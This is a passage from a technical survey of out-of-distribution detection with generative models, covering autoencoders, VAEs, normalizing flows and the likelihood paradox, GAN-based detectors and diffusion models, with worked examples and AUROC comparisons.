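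The usefulness of the score depends on the length of the code. With a code of two numbers, the autoencoder copies every input and the score is useless. With no code, the decoder always returns the average, and the score is the distance from that average. The length can't be chosen from ID data alone, because the error on ID inputs keeps falling as the code gets longer. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl found in 2018 that a reconstruction-based score worked well only when they could tune the model on anomalies. The difficulty of choosing the code length from ID data may be the reason.

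The same failure occurs on images. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained one autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 model reconstructed photographs of house numbers surprisingly well, as did the Fashion-MNIST model with handwritten digits. Plain images can even have smaller errors than ID images because they contain less detail to reconstruct.

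One remedy is a two-sided threshold, which accepts only errors between a lower and an upper limit. With 5,000 held-out ID images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an engineer could set the limits to flag the 125 smallest and 125 largest errors. In the example above, this catches (10, 0), whose error of zero is unusually small, but still accepts (10, 0.1), whose error of 0.01 is ordinary.

Another remedy is to check the code as well as the error, since a code of 10 is far from the training codes. Xiao and colleagues tested a score based on the Mahalanobis distance between codes. Its AUROC was 87.7% for digits against clothing but only 27.9% for house numbers against CIFAR-10, so real outliers often have typical codes too.

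### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that also defines a probability for every image x. The encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code z, and the VAE draws the code from the normal distribution they define, q(z|x). The decoder returns a probability distribution over pixel values, p(x|z). The model also has a prior p(z), a distribution over codes that is fixed in advance and is usually a standard normal.

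The probability of an image, p(x), adds up the contributions of all possible codes, which is too much to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image. If the decoder's distribution is normal with a fixed variance, this is the negative squared error, apart from a scale and a constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the image's code distribution lies from the prior. For a standard normal prior, each number in the code adds

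½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

Suppose a VAE encodes the points in the table by their horizontal coordinate, with σ = 0.1. The divergence is 2.3 nats for the ID point (1, 0.1) and 51.8 nats for the outlier (10, 0). The full bound includes this divergence, so it penalises the outlier that reconstruction error misses.

A VAE can score an input by its reconstruction error or by the negative of the whole evidence lower bound, which estimates −log p(x). Averaging over many random codes gives a tighter estimate but takes longer. On images, the divergence term often has little influence because the reconstruction term sums over thousands of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so an outlier can offset a 50-nat divergence penalty if each value is about 0.016 nats easier to predict.

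### When outliers are more likely than ID images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a good probability model can give outliers a high likelihood, contrary to what researchers had long expected. Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow transforms an image into normally distributed numbers through reversible steps, so it can compute the likelihood exactly. The paper reports the negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

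| Training data | ID test images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The CIFAR-10 difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The same thing happened with VAEs and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as expected.

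Xiao and colleagues measured a likelihood AUROC of 19.3% on house numbers and 0.8% on handwritten digits with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would raise these to 80.7% and 99.2%, but the detector would then always accept random noise, which the original score detected perfectly.

### Proposed explanations

One explanation is that an image can have a high likelihood without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. The log-density falls by half the squared distance, so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. But the chance that a sample lands within half the usual distance of the centre is below 1 in 10^424, because that region has so little volume. Similarly, an all-black image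 had the highest likelihood of any input tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, but the model never generated one.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into a test that flags a batch of inputs if its average negative log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ID data, so the test needs no outliers. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged 37% of batches of two digit images and 94% of batches of ten, and it wrongly flagged 3–4% of clothing batches.

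The test assumes that all inputs in a batch come from the same distribution, so it is unsuitable when outliers arrive one at a time among ordinary inputs. It also fails when outliers have likelihoods similar to those of ordinary inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address the second problem by comparing likelihoods from many points inside a model, but their test still needs batches.

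Typicality doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get high likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute this to their simplicity. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the highest likelihood of 12 image sets and random noise the lowest. When they averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks, making it simpler, its likelihood rose steadily. They also measured complexity by each image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so compressed size alone would be nearly as good a detector as the model's likelihood.

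Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give this a mathematical form. If Q is the distribution of the outliers and p_θ is the model, then

average log-likelihood of outliers = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the outliers, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are. Suppose the ID data have an entropy of 100 nats and the model fits them perfectly, so their average log-likelihood is −100. Outliers with an entropy of 40 and a divergence of 30 average −70, which is higher. A perfect model can therefore rank outliers above ID data if the outliers are simple enough.

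Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge a good objection. If no house number could ever be a CIFAR-10 image, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give them high likelihoods, so imperfect fit must be part of the problem.

A third explanation for the high likelihood of outliers is that most of an image's likelihood comes from predicting each pixel from its neighbours, and edges and smooth areas look much the same in any photograph. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this with a model that uses only pixels within three rows or columns of the one it predicts. Trained on CIFAR-10, it needed 3.25 bits per value on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.12 for a full model. On house numbers, both needed 2.13. Modelling larger structures therefore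 improved the likelihood of ID images but not of the outliers, whose high likelihood came entirely from local patterns.

This evidence is fairly strong, and it is compatible with the simplicity explanation, since simple images are the ones whose pixels are easy to predict. It also suggests correcting the likelihood by comparing it with a second quantity that captures only the generic part, so that the generic part cancels.

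### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor for this purpose. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per pixel value, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per value. A simple outlier may need few bits under the model, but it needs few under the compressor too. The correction takes no extra training and adds only the time needed to compress the image.

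With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, from 58.2% to 73.6%, and with PixelCNN++ the corrected score reached only 53.5%. These figures may be too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with the ID training images. When they scored CIFAR-10's test images in the same way, Glow's AUROC was 61.8% instead of the expected 50%, so overfitting probably explains part of the apparent success on CIFAR-100.

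Xiao and colleagues tested the correction on VAEs, along with an older likelihood ratio that subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model, a second network trained on randomly altered ID images. The table shows AUROC values for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with their own score in the last column.

| Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
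|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.8% | 99.4% | 79.2% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | 19.3% | 91.2% | 26.5% | 87.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 49.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 46.5% | 64.1% | 44.7% | 71.4% |
| Single-colour images | 25.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 97.4% |
| Random noise | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The background ratio requires training two models and still failed on house numbers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's bottleneck causes this failure by smoothing out the pixel-level detail the comparison depends on.

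The complexity correction did well on simple images but failed on noise. Noise hardly compresses, so the correction subtracts a large number from the noise's score, and the VAE's likelihood for noise was not low enough to compensate. But Xiao and colleagues report that the VAE needed 5.98 bits per value for noise drawn uniformly from 256 levels, and no valid probability model can average below 8 bits on such noise. Either the noise was less random than described or the calculation contains an error. Without that problem, the correction might have ranked the noise correctly.

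The compressor is also a setting. For a VAE trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 94.6% with PNG and 55.3% with JPEG 2000. Without sample outliers to test on, an engineer would have no obvious way to choose between them.

### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret measures how much better the VAE could have described an image. The encoder learned to choose good codes for the training images as a group, so its code for an ID image should already be close to the best one. For an outlier, a better code may exist. The method has three steps:

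1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient steps to raise the bound for this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and use the improvement as the detector score.

Suppose the log-likelihood of an ID image rises from −8,800 to −8,750 nats and that of a house-number image rises from −7,700 to −7,500. The house number has the higher likelihood both before and after, but its regret is 200 nats compared with 50 for the ID image, so the detector correctly ranks it as more likely to be OOD.

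The decoder must stay fixed because adjusting the whole network lets it fit any single image. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the AUROC on house numbers dropped from 87.5% to 19.5%. Likelihood regret was the only score in the table without a severe failure, although its results on scenes and faces were mediocre. These images have textures similar to those in CIFAR-10, and training without labels does little to make a model separate them.

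The main drawback is running time. Computing the regret took just under 0.3 seconds per image, about forty times the 7 milliseconds that Sun and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, though on different hardware. Each image also needs its own optimisation, so a system can't simply process many images together.

### Likelihood ratios inside a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, from the lowest, which describe fine detail, to the highest, which describe overall content. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) compared two such models, one trained on clothing and one on digits. The models' lower-layer features correlated strongly but their higher-layer features did not, which supports the explanation based on local patterns.

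Their score uses this difference. The model first computes its usual bound, L. It then computes a second bound, L^{>k}, for which it takes only the higher codes from the image and draws the lowest k layers from its own prior, given those higher codes. The score is the difference:

S(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x)

In the second calculation, the model rebuilds the image from its general content and fills in the details from what it learned in training. A three-layer model trained on clothing, with k = 1, gave the following average values in bits per pixel.

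| Test images | All codes from the image | Lowest layer from the prior | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (ID) | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| Handwritten digits (OOD) | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |

The digits have the higher likelihood at first, but their likelihood falls five times as much when the model has to supply the details. The score's AUROC was 96.4%, or 98.4% with a more precise estimate that draws many codes per image. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 81.1% with a four-layer model and 89.1% with a more elaborate ten-layer one.

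These figures are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues report the value of k that gave the highest AUROC on each outlier set. In practice, they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual, which would raise the false-alarm rate unless the thresholds are adjusted. They also expect the score to fail when only low-level details are new, so it is a poor choice for detecting blur or a change of scanner.

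The method needs only one trained model and, unlike likelihood regret, can process images in batches. Checking every level of a model with L layers takes L − 1 forward passes.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, change the input and leave the likelihood as it is. They compare each image with stored ID features from a pretrained encoder and add random noise in proportion to 1 minus the highest cosine similarity. An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets a fifth as much noise as one with a similarity of 0.5. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which lowers their likelihood below that of familiar ones. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets without retraining the flow.

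The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The flow's only information about the image was then the noise level, which comes from the nearest-neighbour comparison. That comparison therefore seems to account for most of the method's performance, and an engineer who already has the encoder and the stored features could probably use the similarity as the score and omit the flow.

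### Why tables of data rarely show the problem

The likelihood failure appears to occur mainly with raw images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained normalizing flows on 47 tabular datasets, in which each example is a row of measurements. The plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 85.75%, the highest of 14 detectors, and the next best had 83.63%. It fell below 50% on only one dataset, of yeast proteins, where 8 of the other 13 detectors also scored below 50%.

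For each detector, they chose the single configuration with the best average AUROC on these same datasets, so the absolute figures are probably a little high, although every detector had the same advantage. They tested flows rather than VAEs. The result may not carry over fully to VAEs, because their likelihoods are only approximate.

One reason for the difference is the number of dimensions, because a slight bias in each dimension can add up to a near-certain error. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose outliers are simpler than ID data and their log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.1 nats per dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, independently across dimensions. With 10 dimensions, the total difference averages 1 nat with a standard deviation of 3.2, and the AUROC is about 38%. With 3,072 dimensions, it averages 307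 nats with a standard deviation of 55, and the AUROC is practically zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer independent components. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. That is still below the 50% expected by chance, so dimension can't fully explain the poor detection.

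The other reason they give is that the columns of a table depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. They estimate that CIFAR-10 has about 11 independent directions of variation, or 0.4% of its 3,072 values, while a table of satellite measurements has 15, or 42% of its columns. With few strongly related columns, a model can't reach a high likelihood just by predicting each value from its neighbours. Tables with thousands of related columns, such as genetic data, may be an exception.

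### Training cost and design choices

Training takes the most computation when images are large. Suppose an engineer adds an autoencoder to the ResNet-50 example, whose encoder and decoder each need as much computation as ResNet-50. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on one image takes about as much as six passes through ResNet-50. At 7 milliseconds per pass, one round through ImageNet takes about 15 hours, and training usually requires many rounds. Processing images in large batches would reduce this time, but setup would still take far longer than for the Mahalanobis detector, which needs only one forward pass over the training set.

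| Cost item | Autoencoder added to the ResNet-50 example |
|---|---|
| Setup computing | about 15 hours for each round of training, before any speed-up from batches |
| Run computing | about 8 billion multiply-adds per reconstruction, twice as much as the classifier |
| Storage | about 200 MB of weights |
| Extra data | no labels or outliers for training; held-out ID images for the threshold |
| Settings to tune | code length, loss, architecture and one or two thresholds |

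The loss determines how much each error counts. Squared error treats every pixel equally, so a change in lighting can outweigh a small unfamiliar object, as it can with nearest-neighbour distance on raw images. VAEs often use a more flexible distribution for each pixel value, but this does not prevent the likelihood failure, which Xiao and colleagues observed with 256 separate probabilities per value.

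The balance between the two terms of the VAE objective seems to matter less. When Xiao and colleagues multiplied the divergence term by factors from 0.1 to 10, the AUROC on house numbers stayed between 15% and 20% for the likelihood and between 83% and 88% for likelihood regret. A larger VAE had a slightly lower AUROC for likelihood regret because it overfitted, which raised the regret of new ID images.

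The prior is another design choice. A single normal distribution is a poor match for data that form separate groups, such as trousers and shoes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, gave each group its own component in the prior. For a VAE trained on trousers and trainers, this made handwritten digits much less likely, raising their average negative log-likelihood from 1,648 to 2,822. But assigning images to components requires class labels or a clustering step. The experiments also used only small subsets of each dataset, because the full sets would have needed many more components.

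A VAE with an ordinary prior can be trained without labels, so it suits a hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans, or a system that predicts a quantity such as bone age and has no classes for a Mahalanobis detector to use. The hospital would need labels only to measure how many outliers the detector catches or to choose between code lengths.

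## Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN learns to produce realistic images, which a detector can compare with its input. Unlike a VAE, it does not estimate how probable an image is.

A GAN has two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the code, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real training image and not a generated one. The two train against each other on a single objective:

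min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training alternates between adjusting D to raise this value and adjusting G to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. If real images are three times as dense as generated ones at some point, D is 0.75 there. If training succeeds completely, the densities match and D is 0.5 for every image of the kind in the training set. It may seem natural to use D as the detector, but an outlier lies where both densities are practically zero. The formula then gives 0/0, and training has done nothing to fix D's output.

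A GAN's generator can draw samples from its distribution p_G but can't compute the likelihood p_G(x) of a given image. If its input code has 200 numbers, the images it can produce form at most a 200-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images, and a new photograph almost never lies exactly on it. Goodfellow and colleagues had to estimate likelihoods by placing a Gaussian around each of many generated samples, a method they say has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions. A GAN also has no encoder to compute an image's code directly.

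### Searching for the code: AnoGAN

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, find the code by trial and correction. Their detector, AnoGAN, works as follows:

1. Draw a random code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Measure how far G(z) is from the input x.
3. Work backwards through the networks to find how each number in z affects that distance, and adjust z to reduce it. The networks themselves stay fixed.
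4. Repeat this 500 times and use the final distance as the detector score.

The distance combines the pixels with the activations f of an inner layer of the discriminator:

S(x) = (1 − λ) · Σ|x − G(z)| + λ · Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after experiments on photographs of faces. The two sums run over different numbers of values, so the same λ would weight them differently with another image size or layer. The score also has no penalty for codes far outside the range used in training, so the search could reproduce an outlier from an unusual code.

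AnoGAN was trained on a million small patches from 270 retinal scans of healthy people and tested on patches from ten healthy and ten diseased cases. Its AUROC for detecting patches with retinal fluid was 89%. The discriminator's output alone reached 72%, and an autoencoder with adversarial training reached only 73% because it tended to reproduce the anomalies too. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error on the test patches, AnoGAN caught 73% of the patches with fluid and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

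This was good evidence that the search could work, but on a narrower problem than OOD detection. Hong and colleagues exclude such studies from their survey because finding disease among healthy images is itself a diagnostic task. By contrast, a detector that protects a diagnostic classifier must accept images of the diseases the classifier was trained on.

The search is very slow because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through both networks. If each network took as long to run as ResNet-50, at 7 milliseconds a pass, 500 steps would require about 2,000 passes, or 14 seconds per image.

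### Learning an encoder: BiGAN, ALI and f-AnoGAN

One way to avoid the search is to train an encoder E that maps an image to its code. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, and Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, independently proposed the same design, known as BiGAN and ALI respectively. The discriminator receives image-code pairs instead of single images. Each pair is either a real image with the encoder's output, (x, E(x)), or a generated image with the code that produced it, (G(z), z).

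The encoder E and generator G never process each other's output during training, but they must become inverses to fool the discriminator. Suppose E assigns a code to a real image but G turns that code into a different image. The generator could not produce this pair of image and code, so a perfect discriminator would recognise that it came from the encoder. Only pairs for which G(E(x)) = x could have come from either network. Donahue and colleagues prove that the optimal networks invert each other on almost all the training distribution. Their proof does not cover outliers, and they found that real networks are rarely exact inverses even on ID images.

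Inexact inversion is a problem for reconstruction-based detectors. Dumoulin and colleagues observed that ALI's reconstructions were sharp but often changed an object's position, colour or style, and sometimes replaced it with a different kind of object. The errors were worse on CIFAR-10 than on simpler image sets. An ordinary photograph can therefore get a high score because its subject appears in a slightly different place in the reconstruction.

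Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018) built a detector on BiGAN in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*. It uses the AnoGAN score but replaces the code that AnoGAN finds by search with the encoder's output, E(x). The discriminator takes the code as input along with each image. On handwritten digits, with each digit in turn left out of training and treated as the anomaly, it beat AnoGAN and a VAE. Scoring took 8 milliseconds per batch on average, compared with 6,657 for AnoGAN. On records of network connections, it caught 95.8% of anomalies, and 92.0% of the records it flagged were anomalies. DAGMM, an autoencoder-based detector that uses no GAN, did about as well. The test flagged the 20% of records with the highest scores, which assumes that the share of anomalies is known.

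A variant of the score uses the discriminator's output for the input instead of comparing discriminator features. Comparing features worked better on digits, but the discriminator's output worked better on network records, so an engineer with only ID data cannot tell which to use. A follow-up, *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), adds a requirement that encoding an image and then decoding it return the original, and measures to stabilise training.

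Schlegl's group took another route in f-AnoGAN, which first trains an ordinary GAN and then fits an encoder to it. *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, gives the encoder's loss as the average over ID images of

(1/n) · ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + (κ/n_f) · ‖f(x) − f(G(E(x)))‖²

where n is the number of pixels, n_f the number of discriminator features and κ a weight. The same two errors make up the detector score. Dividing by n and n_f removes AnoGAN's dependence on image size, and a single pass through the encoder replaces the search. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of retinal imaging, considers it fast enough for real-time use.

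f-AnoGAN trains its encoder directly to reproduce images, so it avoids some of ALI's imprecise reconstructions, but the encoder is trained too late to influence the generator. Dumoulin and colleagues added encoders to finished GANs in two other ways and got worse results than with joint training, partly because the generators could not produce all the data.

### Generating boundary examples

GANs can also supply the outliers that most training sets lack. The researchers who later proposed the Mahalanobis detector, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), did this in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They train the classifier to be accurate on ID images and unsure about everything else, by adding a penalty to its usual loss:

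β · E_out[ KL(U ‖ P(y|x)) ]

Here U gives every class the same probability and P(y|x) is the classifier's output. With three classes, an output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on an outlier gives a divergence of 0.51 nats, while equal probabilities give zero. The detector then uses the maximum softmax probability or ODIN's score.

The penalty requires outliers, and its effect depends heavily on which ones are used. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, FPR95 on house numbers fell from 86.3% to 0.2%, but on TinyImageNet it rose from 86.4% to 90.1%. They argue that outliers just outside the ID data are the most useful, because a classifier with low confidence all around the boundary tends to have low confidence farther out too. In a two-dimensional test, 100 outliers drawn close to the data had this effect, but 100 spread over a larger area left the classifier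 overconfident.

Their generator is therefore trained on two conflicting objectives. The usual GAN objective pulls its images towards the ID data, and the divergence above pushes them towards regions where the classifier is unsure, so the images should settle on the boundary. All three networks train in alternation, and only the classifier is needed afterwards.

With scene photographs as outliers, FPR95 fell from 86.0% to 60.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 53.7% to 1.1% for house numbers, with no loss of classification accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained the networks without outliers, but used 1,000 images from each outlier set to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate from 126 combinations. The original CIFAR-10 classifier was also unusually weak, with a maximum-softmax AUROC of 40.7% on the scenes, which is worse than chance.

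*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) disputes that the generator finds the boundary of the data. In the original demonstration, the classifier had already been trained on outliers close to the data, so it could guide the generator to the boundary. Without that help, the generated points covered only part of the boundary in two dimensions, even after much tuning. The objective rewards samples that the classifier is unsure about but does not require them to surround the data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) repeats the finding and proposes moving each training example slightly off the data instead, which guarantees some outliers near every example. Some of the images Lee and colleagues generated from handwritten digits also still looked like digits, and a classifier should not be trained to be unsure about those.

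The three uses of a GAN have very different costs. The table assumes that each added network costs as much to run as ResNet-50.

| Cost item | AnoGAN | BiGAN or f-AnoGAN | Boundary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | generator, discriminator | generator, discriminator, encoder | generator, discriminator, and the classifier again |
| Added passes per input | about 2,000 | 4 | none |
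| Added time per input | 14 seconds | 28 milliseconds | none |
| Settings besides the GAN's own | λ, number and size of search steps | weight and form of the discriminator term | β |

### Instability and missing modes

A GAN works only if its two networks improve at a similar pace. If the discriminator D gets too far ahead, the generator stops learning. For example, if D gives a generated image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to D's logit is only −0.001, so the generator gets almost no guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise log D, whose slope is 0.999. If the generator gets ahead instead, it may map many codes to the same image and lose the variety of the data.

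Losing variety is the more serious fault for detection. Dumoulin and colleagues tested for it using two-dimensional data in 25 separate clusters, or modes, which they deliberately placed far apart to make the test hard for a GAN. Over ten runs with random training settings, ordinary GANs covered 10.4 clusters on average, with a range from 1 to 22. ALI averaged 13.4. A VAE easily covered all 25 but also put points in the gaps between them.

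If a GAN misses a mode of the ID data, the detector cannot reproduce inputs from that mode and tends to flag them. The overall false-alarm rate may not reveal this. For example, if the GAN misses one of 25 equally common groups of patients, that group makes up 4% of ID inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs can then flag every patient in the group while the false-alarm rate stays at the expected 5%. If the GAN misses more groups, the threshold must rise to accept some of their patients and keep the 95% rate, which lets more outliers pass.

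Training also gives no reliable sign of whether a GAN will make a good detector. The objective equals −log 4 at the ideal solution, where D is 0.5 everywhere, but it has the same value when the discriminator has learned nothing. A GAN can also produce attractive samples while missing modes of the data. Across ten runs on the network records, the share of flags that were correct had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for one version of Zenati and colleagues' detector. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) changed only the loss used to train f-AnoGAN's generator and discriminator, and detection improved on both datasets tested. Picking the best run or the best loss requires labelled outliers.

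The broader comparisons covered below include little testing of GANs. Shafaei and colleagues left them out, and Cao and colleagues ran a single trial of ALI.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model avoids the contest between two networks. It learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε,

x_t = α_t · x + σ_t · ε, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1,

and teaches one network to predict ε from x_t at every noise level t. The loss is an ordinary squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

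To score an input, a detector adds noise, uses the model to remove it and measures how much the result differs from the original. The noise hides part of the image, and the model fills in that part from what it learned about ID data. The noise level plays the same role as the code length of an autoencoder. The table gives the average squared error of the best possible one-step denoiser for the two-dimensional example from the section on VAEs, where the data have a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The share of noise is σ_t².

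| Point | 1% noise | 36% noise | 99% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), ID | 0.015 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| (10, 0), OOD | 0.022 | 13.2 | 98.0 |
| (0, 2), OOD | 1.02 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

With 1% noise, the error at (10, 0) is 1.5 times the ID error, and the error at (0, 2) is 68 times the ID error. With 99% noise, the factors are 98 at (10, 0) and 4 at (0, 2). The autoencoder with a one-number code missed (10, 0). A middle noise level catches both outliers here, but the best level depends on the kind of outlier, so using several levels is safer.

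*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes a diffusion-based detector published by Graham and colleagues in 2023. The detector reconstructs each image from a range of noise levels and combines the squared error with a distance between network features. If full noise removal takes 50 steps, reconstructing from ten evenly spaced levels takes 5 + 10 + … + 50 = 275 passes through the model, or about two seconds per image if each pass takes as long as a ResNet-50 pass.

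A single denoising step takes only one pass for each noise sample. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the error from this step as its score and reports that it matched or beat older detectors on three sets of tabular data. DiffPath (2024) uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise, then measures how fast the path between them changes and how sharply it bends. It needs a pass for every step along the path, but one model can serve different ID datasets without retraining.

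Like autoencoders, diffusion models can reconstruct outliers well. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) therefore add a second signal, the sensitivity of the denoising network's inner features, which stays informative when reconstruction error is misleading. They report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest baselines, with much less computation at run time.

### Density in pixels and in features

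Diffusion models can also estimate likelihood. An equation called the probability-flow ODE moves an image to pure noise along a deterministic path. The log-likelihood of the image is the log-density of its end point under the noise distribution, plus a term for how much the path expands or compresses the space around it. When computed on pixels, this likelihood fails in the same way as the likelihoods from flows and VAEs, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes.

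Järve and colleagues asked whether likelihood itself causes the failure or only its use on pixels. Density depends on the coordinates in which it is measured. If two points have densities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a change of coordinates stretches the space around only the first tenfold, its density drops to 0.04 and it becomes the more anomalous of the two. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by ID density gives the best possible AUROC if outliers are spread evenly, an assumption that Sun and colleagues made for nearest neighbours. This assumption might suit features better than pixels.

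To test this, they trained a diffusion model on the last features of ResNet-18 classifiers and compared three scores. The exact likelihood uses both terms described above, and the prior likelihood uses only the density of the end point. For the diffusion loss, they added the maximum amount of noise to the features and measured the model's error in predicting that noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes. The score is the highest softmax probability computed from the five negated errors. These are the AUROC values for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

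| Detector | CIFAR-10 (near / far) | CIFAR-100 (near / far) | ImageNet-200 (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 87.29% / 91.74% | 76.23% / 79.38% | 52.24% / 63.83% |
| Prior likelihood | 89.36% / 92.54% | 75.87% / 78.05% | 59.09% / 71.05% |
| Diffusion loss | 87.67% / 90.39% | 79.54% / 76.76% | 80.93% / 85.72% |
| Single Gaussian, no correlations | 69.24% / 75.40% | 70.48% / 67.21% | 70.89% / 77.19% |
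| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% / 92.20% | 80.15% / 82.92% | 82.57% / 88.06% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% / 92.96% | 80.18% / 82.40% | 81.57% / 93.16% |

The exact likelihood computed on features separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93.28%, compared with 8.3% for Glow's likelihood on pixels. Likelihood can evidently work when computed on suitable features. These features also have far fewer dimensions than the images and come from a network trained with class labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains the improvement.

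Results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, were much less encouraging. The exact likelihood performed close to chance on near-OOD images, and even a single Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or needed longer training. On CIFAR-100, the model seemed to have overfitted, since new ID images got lower likelihoods than training images. The prior likelihood may be more robust because the model learns heavy noise first. After 59 rounds of training on one dataset, the prior likelihood already separated outliers from ID images, while the exact likelihood did not.

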